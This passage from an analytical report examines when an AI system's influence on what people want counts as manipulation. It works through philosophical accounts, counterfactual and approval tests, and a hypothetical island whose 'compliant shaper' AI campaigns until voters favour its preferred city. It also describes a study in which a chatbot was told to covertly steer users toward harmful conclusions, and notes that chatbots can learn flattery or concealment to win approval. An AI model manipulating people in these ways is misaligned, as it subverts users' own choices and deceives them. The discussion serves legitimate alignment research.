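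The two ideas lead to opposite verdicts on Derek's assistant. If it scores its plans as if Derek will always want to be a poet, it gains nothing by changing what he wants. But every policy that scores best makes him a poet, which does change what he wants. Carroll and colleagues would say that the objective creates an incentive for influence, because they ask whether all the best policies change the person. Farquhar and colleagues ask whether the change is a means to the reward, and here it is only a side effect.

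Removing the motive is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many different directions. Like Hayek's defence of advertising, this depends on the influences not all pushing the same way. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the content a person finds most interesting may also be what would radicalise them. A system that recommended what interested the person would then keep radicalising them, even though nobody had aimed at that result.

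This is still progress against the compliant shaper. Its campaign was worthwhile only because it changed the vote, and it would get no credit for that under a path-specific score. The coastal road remains a problem, since the system builds it for other reasons and it happens to make people want the city.

### When the influence is the truth

All these methods treat preferences as more trustworthy if the AI had no part in them. The forum post's objection is that even straightforwardly true information can change what a person wants. Suppose the island's system discovers that the sea will cover the villages within ten years. A rule against any departure from the baseline would forbid it from telling anyone who would not have found out on their own.

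The best reply distinguishes preferences from beliefs. The flood warning changes how the islanders vote, but they preferred dry houses to flooded ones all along. If designers protected only people's rankings of fully described outcomes, the system could tell people facts, including the flood warning and the bus timetable, without breaking the rule. A rule that protected people's states of mind more broadly would forbid both.

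Changes in belief don't explain every change in what people choose. A person who spends a month nursing a dying relative may come to rank a long life differently without learning any new facts about death. People also find out what they like by trying it, as the novel readers in Hayek's example did. And designers see people's choices, not their complete rankings, so when a choice changes they have to work out whether a belief or a preference has changed.

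The post also considers changing the baseline in reply. Designers could ask what a person would conclude alone, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and object only when the AI pushes the person away from that conclusion. This would allow the flood warning and probably some of Charlie's therapy. But someone has to decide which conditions count as good, and the post's author doesn't know what training would give an AI such an abstract motive. The standard would also no longer be a preference that anyone has held or would in practice have come to hold.

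### When no untouched baseline is left

Every version except the initial-preference rule depends on knowing, or at least modelling, how people's wants would have developed under some alternative. This is plausible for a new recommender system in a town that had none last year, but much less plausible for someone who has talked to AI systems since childhood. The initial-preference rule also covers fewer people over time, because children born after the system arrives have no preferences from before it. Over the island's fifty-year plan, such children would become a large share of the adults.

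When there are several AI systems, the comparison is misleading as well as difficult. Suppose five systems all promote the city, and any one of them could win a majority for it alone. Each estimates what the islanders would want if it had done nothing. They would still want the city, because the other four would have persuaded them. By this comparison, none of the five influenced the majority, although together they determined it. Designers could instead compare with a world without all five, but if people rely on such systems for work, news and medicine, nobody has evidence of what they would want in that world.

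Carroll and colleagues concede that the policy of doing nothing is hard to define in practice, but argue that it is still useful for analysing how systems behave. They add that when designers can't say what doing nothing would mean, they have more reason to be careful. Researchers have also tried to approximate the baseline. One way would be to switch a system off for a random sample of users and compare them with the rest. This would estimate the effect of one system over a few months fairly well, but would underestimate the effect on a whole society because the people in the sample still talk to everyone else.

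The most promising reply is to allow a baseline that includes AI. Of the ways to set one that Farquhar and colleagues list, they find a default policy that people already trust the most principled. A news service might compare its recommendations with a list of the day's stories in order of publication, even if other AI systems wrote some of them. This comparison doesn't require a history without AI, and engineers could run the default on a sample of users to see its effects. But people must agree on a default, and it will influence them too. Readers of a chronological list see more of whoever publishes most often. Choosing that list means judging this influence acceptable, and the appeal to untouched preferences was supposed to avoid judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

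## Telling counsel from manipulation

If designers must judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, they could do so openly. An AI system could then change what people want, as teachers and friends do, and an outcome that followed their new wants would still count as their own if those wants had formed in the right way. Under this rule, the flood warning would be counsel, and the islanders could consider it when they voted. A campaign that worked by wearing them down would be manipulation, and the vote after it would not show that they were in control. It is difficult to define the right way for wants to form.

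### Whose desire is it?

One answer looks only at the person's present state of mind. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as smoke, from desires about one's own desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Someone's will is free when the desires that move them are the ones they want to be moved by. An addict who takes a drug while wishing his craving did not rule him lacks this freedom. So does someone who doesn't care which desires move him, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton.

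This account sensibly treats a man's will as unfree when his video feed keeps him watching until two in the morning while he wishes he could stop. But if the system that runs the feed also led him to approve of the habit, his desires would fit together and the account would count his will as free. The same would be true of the islanders if the compliant shaper's campaign left them wanting the city and glad to want it.

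Frankfurt complicates this reading in a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page. He writes that a person can feel the lack of free will when he realises that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". An islander who learned how the campaign worked might feel this. But Frankfurt's remark is about what the person notices, and gives no test of whose doing the match was. On the usual reading, only the present match matters.

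John Christman argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it came about. It is their own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. He also requires that nothing impaired their ability to reflect on the process, and that their reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

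To apply Christman's test to an islander who now wants the city, we would show her which messages the system chose for her and why, and ask whether she would have resisted at the time. She might well have resisted messages that played on her loneliness, but probably not ones that told her about the new hospital. Her answer is useful only if the campaign left her able to judge it. The system could also persuade her that playing on people's loneliness is harmless, and Christman would then have to show that this had impaired her reflection rather than just given her another opinion. The test can also be too strict. A pianist who hated and fought her childhood lessons may now love playing more than anything else, yet Christman's conditions seem to imply that this love is not her own.

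In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele uses two characters to show that the history of a person's values matters. Ann and Beth are philosophers in the same department. Ann works extremely hard because, over many years and by her own efforts, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as able but less industrious, and the dean wants more from her. As Gorin (2014) recounts in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the dean hires psychologists who learn what motivates Beth, then brainwash her, instilling the attitudes of a highly productive scholar and erasing whatever held her back. Beth is now Ann's psychological twin and just as content with her values.

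If only the present fit between desires mattered, we would have to judge both women alike. Mele thinks that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, because the brainwashing bypassed the abilities Beth would have used to examine or resist the change. A defender of Frankfurt can reply that Beth now acts as freely as Ann does, and that the dean wronged the earlier Beth. But this reply doesn't settle who controls the outcome. If the dean brainwashed the whole department and let its members vote on their teaching loads, the dean would have decided the result, however freely they voted.

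Beth's case is less helpful for judging an AI system that only talks to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) classes radical reprogramming like hers as global manipulation and contrasts it with everyday tactics such as guilt trips. Few philosophers have examined how the two relate. The islanders heard a campaign and thought about it, so its method was closer to the everyday kind. To decide whether the campaign took anything away from them, we need a way to recognise manipulation in ordinary talk.

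### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The definition fits subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, guilt trips are hard to miss, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone does so openly and for an obvious purpose. An AI assistant could be just as open, ending every conversation on the island with a plea for the city until some people agreed just to stop the pleading.

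Exposure might still weaken manipulation that depends on being hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might recommend high-risk decisions to someone who asked about managing money.

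For 238 participants, a warning appeared after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, and an explanation of how the tactic might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without the warning, tags or explanations.

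On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting, while those who saw warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot less, although the warnings affected their plans to follow its advice less than their view of how ethical it was. They showed no sign of resistance in about 40% of their messages. When they pushed back, they mostly disputed what the chatbot said (28% of messages) or tried to change how it was answering (24%). They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of messages.

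Disclosure made this chatbot less persuasive, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the disclosure was responsible. In one conversation, participants learned about the chatbot's tactics, its aims and the possibility that it was manipulative, and some may simply have discounted whatever it said next. Since everyone in the study talked to a manipulative chatbot, we also can't tell whether the same disclosure would have turned people against honest advice. The study measured beliefs in a single session, and a mistaken belief about the safety of an investment may be easier to correct than a change in what someone cares about.

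The tags also relied on access to the chatbot's plan. Smith and colleagues had the chatbot choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface took the tags from that choice. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model given the same task hardly agreed with them. Someone monitoring the island's system from outside would usually have only the text.

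### Good reasons, weak spots and selfish aims

Many philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A strict reading of this definition covers hypnosis but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, because their targets still deliberate. A reading that counts any non-rational influence is too broad. It would include dressing up for a job interview and showing smokers graphic portrayals of dangers they may already know about, both examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

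Gorin argues that someone can manipulate you using only good reasons. Suppose a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and, to win your trust, spends that time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he told you was well supported, but if you later read his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. An AI system might likewise give the islanders years of excellent advice on crops and medicine so that they would believe it about the city, and anyone who checked each piece of advice would find nothing wrong with it.

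Gorin explains such cases by saying that manipulators care whether a reason will work, not whether it is good, and that good reasons often work best. If he is right, an honest adviser and a manipulator can offer the same reason and differ only in why they offer it.

Another proposed mark of manipulation is that it exploits a weakness. People may decide differently about a treatment depending on whether they hear that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die, and a doctor can take advantage of this. Gorin imagines a doctor who does this to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that fits the patient's own considered judgements. He calls this manipulation but thinks nothing is wrong with it. If we reserve the word for objectionable influence, exploiting a weakness is not enough to make influence manipulative.

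It isn't necessary either. In another of Gorin's cases, a man stands to inherit money from his cousin, who believes in God and has concluded after long reflection that life without God would not be worth living. The man finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them, intending his cousin to die. The cousin thinks them over and kills himself. His decision involved no bias or lapse of reasoning, although we may well think he was mistaken about what makes life worth living.

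Some defenders of "nudges", which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented, reply that every choice has to be presented somehow. A doctor has to give one of the two figures first, and an AI assistant has to list options in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, and the fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him.

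Self-interest does not reliably separate manipulation from counsel. One reader of Steven Byrnes's forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* suggests that persuading someone for their own good is counsel, while persuading them of something that is bad for them and good for you is manipulation. But people can also manipulate someone for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend may be justified, but it would have been better to find another way. And a dentist's honest advice about a bad tooth is not manipulation just because the dentist charges a fee. If the island's system promoted the city because living there would be better for everyone, that alone would not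 make the campaign counsel.

Some philosophers have given up on finding a definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book treats it as a matter of degree, where cases resemble the clearest examples more or less closely and there is no sharp boundary. He thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation partly means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism.

### Can the distinction survive good predictions?

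Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the human brain, doubts that a very capable AI system would see people as anything other than mechanisms. In his 2026 post, he argues roughly as follows:

1. When we say that someone has been manipulated into an action, we trace the action back to another person's will. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, we say that the button was pressed because of what Bob wanted.
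2. We stop tracing at somebody's will because we imagine that a will has no causes of its own.
3. In fact, everyone's will has causes, such as their biology and their surroundings.
4. As AI systems improve, their concepts will follow the world more closely. The better a system can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision came from the person or from whatever acted on them.
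5. So wanting to avoid manipulation, in the ordinary sense of the word, would not reliably restrain such a system.
6. None of the replacement definitions that researchers have proposed would do the job.
7. So there may be no definition of manipulation that is usable in AI design.

Byrnes calls the conclusion his current guess. He is looking for what AI researchers call a "True Name", a definition robust enough that a system can pursue it single-mindedly without finding loopholes. The candidates he rejects include an AI with no stake in what people come to want, an idea covered in a later section.

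His second premise resembles Chisholm's view that a responsible person is a prime mover unmoved. Chisholm thought people really are like this. Byrnes thinks they are not, and doubts that the ordinary idea of manipulation can survive once people stop believing it. A commenter on the post replied with a description of deception that doesn't mention free will: one party tells another falsehoods or half-truths, the second predictably forms false beliefs, and acting on those beliefs serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes answered that any single example may avoid free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms still affects how people use the concept. The commenter's description fits Bob's lie better than it fits the island, where the system's statements may all be true and may leave nobody misinformed.

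The fourth premise is the most troubling. Suppose the island's system can give any of several truthful briefings about the two futures. If it can't predict their effects, it can set out the facts and leave the rest to the islanders. But suppose it can predict that 600 people will want the city after a briefing that starts with the new hospital, 450 after one that starts with the fishing grounds, and 300 if it gives no briefing. Then whatever it does, it chooses how many people will want the city. It could decline to look at its predictions, but as Byrnes points out, choosing not to think about the consequences is not the same as leaving a decision to someone else.

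Prediction makes it impossible for the system to stay neutral, but some ways of forming a preference can still be better than others, and a perfect predictor could tell them apart. One briefing might give the islanders a more accurate picture of the city, or prompt them to ask harder questions. Similarly, an optician who understood exactly how eyes and brains produce images could still tell a patient who was seeing a tree from one who was hallucinating it.

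A system can satisfy Byrnes's fifth premise and still have a concept of manipulation. People who are good at changing others' desires usually apply the concept only to other people, and describe what they do themselves as inspiration or leadership. Byrnes gives the example of the book title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which uses "influence" rather than "manipulate". An AI with a strong goal, a respect for social norms and a dislike of manipulation might gradually shift the norms towards its goal while classing each step as helpful counsel.

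### A mind whose parts leave one another alone

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that a precise idea of non-manipulation probably does exist. He suggests that general intelligence works by breaking problems into smaller ones and giving each to another instance of the same general problem-solver. An instance could often do better at its own goal by replacing a neighbour's goal with it, since two instances would then be working on it. If instances did this all the time, the mind as a whole could not solve anything complicated. So any general intelligence built this way must somehow stop its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this. He admits that his argument doesn't indicate what that way is.

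Byrnes answered with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet wool sweater. On his reading of Wentworth, the part of the mind in charge of drying might find that only the hottest dryer setting would work, but that it would shrink the sweater, and so delete the goal of looking nice. Byrnes thinks this doesn't happen because the mind has no such separate parts. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where we focus on one area but still interpret it in the context of the rest. In the same way, the wish to look nice stays in the background while we think about the dryer. The lesson for AI would be that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in the background and drop any idea that would offend them, which he regards as already the obvious approach.

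A commenter also pointed out that the drying task has no reason to delete the other goal. The task would take up more of the person's attention, and the other goal would suffer as a side effect. People do get absorbed in a task and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed but said that people notice the failure afterwards and learn to avoid it.

Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his argument may not apply to the island. The parts of a mind get their goals from a larger plan, so "leave the other parts' goals alone" is a clear instruction. The islanders have no larger plan that determines what each should want, and many are still deciding. A system that left their goals alone would not brainwash them, but it also could not teach them anything that might change those goals.

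### Unreal, or only undefined?

Several readers of the post thought Byrnes was asking for too much. One wrote that drawing the line takes judgement, which people can supply with decent if imperfect results. A user could tell an AI system to avoid anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases for the user to rule on. Another reader objected that a system with an aim of its own might arrange things so that the user never asked the awkward question. Byrnes worries that people's judgement can itself shift gradually under the system's influence.

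People also disagree about which cases count as manipulation. Max Harms, who proposed the do-nothing comparison as a stopgap, commented that an AI may tell him that a shop is closed, but should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. An animal welfare campaigner might call the same stories moral education.

Such disagreements suggest that the boundary is vague, but not that there is no difference between Bob's lie and an honest flood warning. People could tell many poisonous plants from edible ones long before chemistry, even though some of their explanations were badly wrong. The belief in an uncaused will may likewise be a bad explanation of a real difference. Byrnes leaves room for this, since he accepts that many everyday ideas about physics correspond imperfectly to exact ones. He compares manipulation with socks, which we can be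 confident exist even if we can't define them mathematically. He thinks we should be less confident that "manipulation" refers to something real, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it doesn't.

AI design faces a serious problem even if only the weaker claim is true, that nobody can yet specify the distinction for a machine. A rough definition can work in law because courts can deal with new cases as they come up. Cass Sunstein, who helped originate the idea of nudges, proposes a legal right against manipulation and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate. But if engineers train a capable system to avoid whatever they have labelled manipulation, and it still gains by changing people's minds, it has an incentive to find kinds of influence they did not label.

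Designers can still prohibit particular tactics without defining manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often enough to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether that feature is a problem. The island's designers might forbid lies and threats, and require the system to drop the subject when someone asks it to. These rules would prevent many campaigns, but they would still allow a year of truthful briefings that the system had picked from thousands because they would win votes for the city.

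## Requiring that people endorse the influence

Designers who ban particular tactics are still deciding for everyone else which kinds of influence are acceptable. They could instead leave that decision to the people whose wants change. The counterfactual test would then still require that the outcome follow what people want, but also that they approve of how the AI system changed those wants. Christman's requirement that a person would not have resisted the process is similar. But whether people approve may depend on when they are asked and their state of mind at the time.

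Suppose an AI system could influence someone in several ways, and let 0 stand for no influence at all. Write Y_j(i) = 1 if the person, after undergoing influence j, would approve of influence i. The condition then has four versions:

- Approval beforehand: Y_0(i) = 1.
- Approval afterwards: Y_i(i) = 1.
- Approval by every self the person might become: Y_j(i) = 1 for every j, including 0.
- Approval on reflection: Y_r(i) = 1, where r is a process of learning and thinking under ideal conditions.

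### Glad afterwards

Requiring that people approve of the influence afterwards is the easiest version to meet by force. When the dean's psychologists brainwashed Beth to make her industrious, they could also have made her grateful for the brainwashing.

An AI system that aims at this kind of approval has an incentive to create it. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that scores everything a system does by how the person would rate it in their final state of mind. In their example, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but would rate it at +100 once he believed them. Only the later rating counts, so converting Bob is the best policy even if the system acts just once. They suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because people compare responses after reading them. Without precautions, a chatbot may learn to win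 approval by flattery, by sounding authoritative or by hiding information.

The same difficulty came up in the debate about nudges. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) defends this standard with examples. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic images on the packets make him quit. Both men wanted the result before the nudge and are glad of it afterwards.

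Mary's case is harder. Automatic enrolment puts her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, which she prefers. If it had put her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. She approves of whichever nudge she gets, so the planner can't use her approval to choose between the two. Thomas, who is unsure about having an operation, likewise follows his doctor's advice whether the doctor recommends the operation or warns him against it.

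Sunstein accepts that the standard gives no single answer here, but thinks it still rules some things out, such as a cafeteria steering people to salads they dislike. He admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with meeting the standard by altering preferences, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. To choose between Mary's two plans, he would ask directly which is better for her welfare.

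The economist Robert Sugden replied in 2018 that such approval may not last. Thomas agrees to the operation while thinking about it in the way his doctor described it. If he then reads a website that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused. His judgement of what is better for him depends on the context, so it can't determine the context in which he should choose. Sugden thinks psychology gives us no grounds for supposing that people have a stable preference underneath their errors that could resolve this. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) finds the same inconsistency in *Nudge*, which relies on "purified" preferences although behavioural economics has found that people lack a stable ranking.

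Designers could apply Sugden's point by requiring that people still approve of the influence after seeing the other side presented well. This would expose a campaign whose converts change their minds as soon as they read a critical newspaper, but not one that had prepared them to dismiss the newspaper.

It also matters whether people approve of the influence itself or only its result. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, points out that someone who wants to be the author of their own life may be glad of a choice and still resent the nudge that led to it. An islander could likewise enjoy the harbour city and object to the campaign. Asking islanders about the campaign is therefore better than asking about the city, though a thorough enough campaign would make them approve of both.

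### Asked in advance

Requiring people's approval beforehand lets their earlier selves veto the influence. This would have protected Beth, and Bob before he became a believer. But it can also block changes that people would later have good reason to value.

The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem for nudges in 2019, using choices that transform what a person cares about. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard is indeterminate for such choices because people might be happy either way. Pettigrew takes up the problem with two imaginary people deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers show how much each person values the two possible lives.

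| Person | Time of judgement | Value of a child-free life | Value of a parent's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose the government nudges Happy Parent into adopting. Happy Parent is glad afterwards, but the government has steered them towards a goal they did not have, knowing that their goals would change. Requiring their approval beforehand prevents this, because at that point they value not adopting at 12 and adopting at only 8. But it also makes them miss out on a life that they would have come to value at 128.

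People can agree to a change before they can appreciate its result, so the veto is less severe than it looks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people sometimes practise an art form to come to appreciate it better. The veto does block growth that nobody would have asked for, such as a friendship with someone you expected to dislike.

Requiring approval both before and after doesn't solve the problem either. Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting replaces a life they would have valued at 120 with one they value at 12. Pettigrew proposes averaging the judgements of a person's present and future selves, using weights the person chooses within limits. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores 99 for Unhappy Parent (¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12), below the 120 for not adopting, so the nudge is illegitimate.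 For Happy Parent, adopting scores 38 (¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128), above the 12 for not adopting. The nudge that looked objectionable therefore becomes legitimate, as long as Happy Parent also favours adopting afterwards.

This may be the right advice for someone thinking about adoption, but it is risky as a rule for persuasive AI. With Happy Parent's numbers, the average favours adopting unless the present self gets more than about 97% of the weight. A campaign that left the islanders very enthusiastic about the city would likewise pass under almost any weighting, and the more enthusiasm it produced, the more easily it would pass. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but that exception would not apply here because loving a city is not abhorrent.

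### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter condition. Let EU_θ(π) be how well a policy π can be expected to do, with every step rated by the same state of mind θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every state of mind θ that the person could reach,

where π₀ is again the policy of doing nothing. If several policies qualify, the system picks one that no other qualifying policy beats for some states of mind without doing worse for others.

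This condition is hard to cheat. Converting an islander to the city would normally replace someone who objects to the campaign with someone who approves of it. Here the original objection still blocks the campaign, because the islander must endorse it in every state of mind they could be in, not just the one they end up in.

The drawback is that at least one of a person's possible selves will object to almost any influence. Bob currently rates conspiracy material at −100, so any policy that shows it to him is worse by his current standards than doing nothing. In that example, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies. Carroll and colleagues say that when a system has no unambiguously good action available, its designers may need to ask whether to build it at all.

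The more persuasive an AI is, the more the condition restricts it. Suppose an honest medical adviser could turn a patient into someone who regards all medical advice as an insult, though it never would. Because the patient could be brought to that state of mind, and would then rather have had no advice, the condition requires the adviser to keep quiet. A less persuasive adviser, which could not change the patient in this way, would be free to help.

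The condition can also be too lenient. Adopting is unambiguously desirable for Unhappy Parent, because each of their possible selves ranks parenthood above the alternative. But each self compares the two lives only by its own standards, so these rankings don't reflect that the change in preferences has made both lives seem much worse.

### What people would approve on reflection

Perhaps what people would approve of if they fully understood the situation matters more than what they approve of now or later. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed such a goal for a powerful AI. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains it, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". It would do this for humanity as a whole and find the desires that converge. By this standard, a campaign on the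 island would be acceptable if better-informed versions of the islanders would approve of it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a more modest version, in which an AI system serves the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. They call this a partial solution. It handles changes in belief, but not people whose values drift, who deliberately take up a new way of life, or who are transformed by an experience, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones. For example, an islander who loves the villages and one who loves the city may know the same facts.

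Carroll and colleagues also find it far from clear how anyone would put extrapolated volition into practice. The idealised islanders will never exist, so nobody can ask them whether a prediction of their views is right. Whoever makes the prediction decides which facts they learn, in what order, and how long they think. If the compliant shaper made it, the system would be predicting whether people would approve of its own campaign. Another system could make the prediction, but people would then need to trust that system's idea of a wiser islander. Carroll and colleagues add that choosing one state of mind as the correct standard is itself a value judgement, and that we may be unable to reach the states of mind we aspire to.

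There is also no obvious point at which to stop. Yudkowsky jokes at the start of his paper that it should not become badly out of date until late June, when he plans to have an unexpected insight, and an added note says that the insight took two days.

Even an honest prediction may not give a single answer. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Humans are not agents* describes a hypothetical person who does not want to live beyond a hundred, but who every year will want to live until the next. If the yearly wishes always take priority, the person will want to live forever. They have no settled view about which wish should come first. Whoever manages their schedule must send them to one of two philosophers, either Professor R. T. Long, who will advise them to follow their long-term preferences, or Paul Kurtz, who will advise them to follow their short-term ones. Whichever they meet first will convince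 them after some argument, and nobody they meet later will change their mind.

The question of what this person would want on reflection then has two stable answers. The case resembles Mary's health plans, except that this person has thought the matter through. The scheduler can't avoid influencing the person either, because the example requires them to meet at least one philosopher. Armstrong argues that an AI system that helps people while learning what they want will often be in the scheduler's position. Yudkowsky's search for desires that converge would presumably find none on this question, but the person would still have to meet one of the philosophers first.

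Sending both philosophers at once would be fairer, but one of them would still have to speak first. Pettigrew cites experiments by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji in which people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer items they saw in quick succession. This is weak evidence about how people form considered views on death, which they can take years to think over. On many questions, people may well reach the same view on reflection, whichever arguments they hear first. But a test that depends on this needs evidence that it holds for the question at hand, and there is none for the choice between city and villages.

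### Approval of the approval

All four versions use approval to check whether a preference is a person's own. But approval is itself a preference, about how one's wants should form, and an AI system can shape it too. This leads to a regress:

1. The islanders want the city, and the AI system may have produced that want.
2. To rule out a problem, we check whether they approve of how the want arose.
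3. The system may have produced this approval as well.
4. We therefore need to check whether they approve of how the approval arose, and the same doubt applies to the answer.

Alice's taste for vegetables seemed unobjectionable because she had asked her assistant for it. If the assistant had spent the previous month hinting that she should ask, her request would need checking too.

The regress shows that people's approval of the system's influence can't prove that the approval is independent of that influence. It doesn't show that the system has in fact shaped anyone's approval. The system would only have to influence attitudes up to the level at which people stop checking, not an endless series of them. Checking extra levels may still be useful in practice, since someone might be easy to persuade about harbours but much harder to persuade that a machine should be persuading them.

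Asking people for their views can influence their answers. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% agreed that they did. Sugden objected that the question began by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue, which he called a classic nudge. He thought it would be better to see how many people sign up for schemes that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. About 3,000 accounts were locked each week, or roughly 0.1% of users. The two figures measure different things, since many people who lack self-control don't gamble too much. But wording sways what people sign up for less easily than what they tell a survey.

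### Where the checking could stop

People could end the regress by fixing the terms of influence before it begins. Before switching the system on, the islanders might vote that it may publish facts and answer questions but may not campaign. This rule is less rigid than serving people's initial preferences, because it limits only the system's methods and the islanders can still come to want the city. But if they can amend the rule later, the system may influence the amendment, and if they can't, their children must live under terms set by people who had no experience of such a system. Requiring two votes several years apart for any amendment would make the rule harder to undermine, but a system that kept influencing people over those years could still do it.

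The islanders could instead ask a jury from another island, which the system has not influenced. The jurors would have to judge only how the campaign worked, because if they judged whether the city was better, their own wants would settle the outcome. They would also have to read the messages that won over the islanders, and might be won over themselves. As a precaution, half the jury could read the messages while the other half reads only a description of the methods. If those who read the messages were much more favourable, that would be a warning sign, although it might also mean that the messages contained good arguments. This approach depends on finding outsiders, which gets harder as more of the world uses the same few systems.

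Another possibility is to stop at something other than a preference, as Sunstein does when he turns to Mary's welfare. Paul and Sunstein think that a welfare standard might also settle transformative choices, despite serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared. Approval can still be evidence that an influence was good for someone. It is good evidence if 95% of people approve after an influence that was good for them and only 20% after one that was bad, but it is no evidence if an AI system can get 95% to approve in either case. A welfare standard would, however, require arguing about what makes a life go well, which some people hoped to avoid.

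Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles. They think a good assistant lets a person's values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating the person. This requires distinguishing counsel from manipulation, which nobody can yet do precisely. They also want the people affected to negotiate these standards, but an AI system could influence the negotiation. The regress therefore returns unless some standards are right for reasons other than people's agreement. For example, a rule against lying may be right even among people who have come to enjoy the lies.

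One of their suggestions is that when a person faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps the person understand it while remaining agnostic about which option is best. This requirement does not depend on anyone's approval. It applies to the assistant's own aims, and it could hold whatever the person came to want.

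## Requiring that the AI's own aims not settle the outcome

If an assistant is agnostic about which option is best, people should end up with the same result as they would have if its makers had given it a favourite. This suggests adding a fourth condition to the counterfactual test, the aim condition, which requires that the result would have been the same if the AI system had favoured a different outcome. The formulation and its results for the island case are this report's own analysis, though one published proposal comes close to the formulation.

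### Changing the aim instead of the wish

The counterfactual test sets people's preferences, P, by hand and looks at what the system delivers. The aim condition sets what the system favours, A, and lets people's preferences develop from there. A system may also act on its aim directly, as the rigid system does when it builds the city regardless of the vote. The outcome can therefore depend on both, so that O = g(P, A), where P = f(A, U) as before. The condition requires that

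g(f(a, U), a) be the same for every outcome a that the system might have favoured,

while U, everything else that shapes people's wants, keeps its actual value.

The island's three systems all favour future X, the city. The table also shows which future each would have brought about if it had favoured future Y, the villages.

| System | Actual outcome | Outcome if the system had favoured Y | Counterfactual test | Aim condition |
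|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | Y | Y | Pass | Pass |
| Rigid system | X | Y | Fail | Fail |
| Compliant shaper | X | Y | Pass | Fail |

The condition separates the servant from the other two, which build the city only because they favour it. The counterfactual test is still needed, because a system that ignored the islanders and tossed a coin would meet the condition. The condition does rule out the system that favoured the villages and stood ready to campaign if a majority turned against them. That system influenced nobody, but if it had favoured the city, it would have campaigned for the city and probably won.

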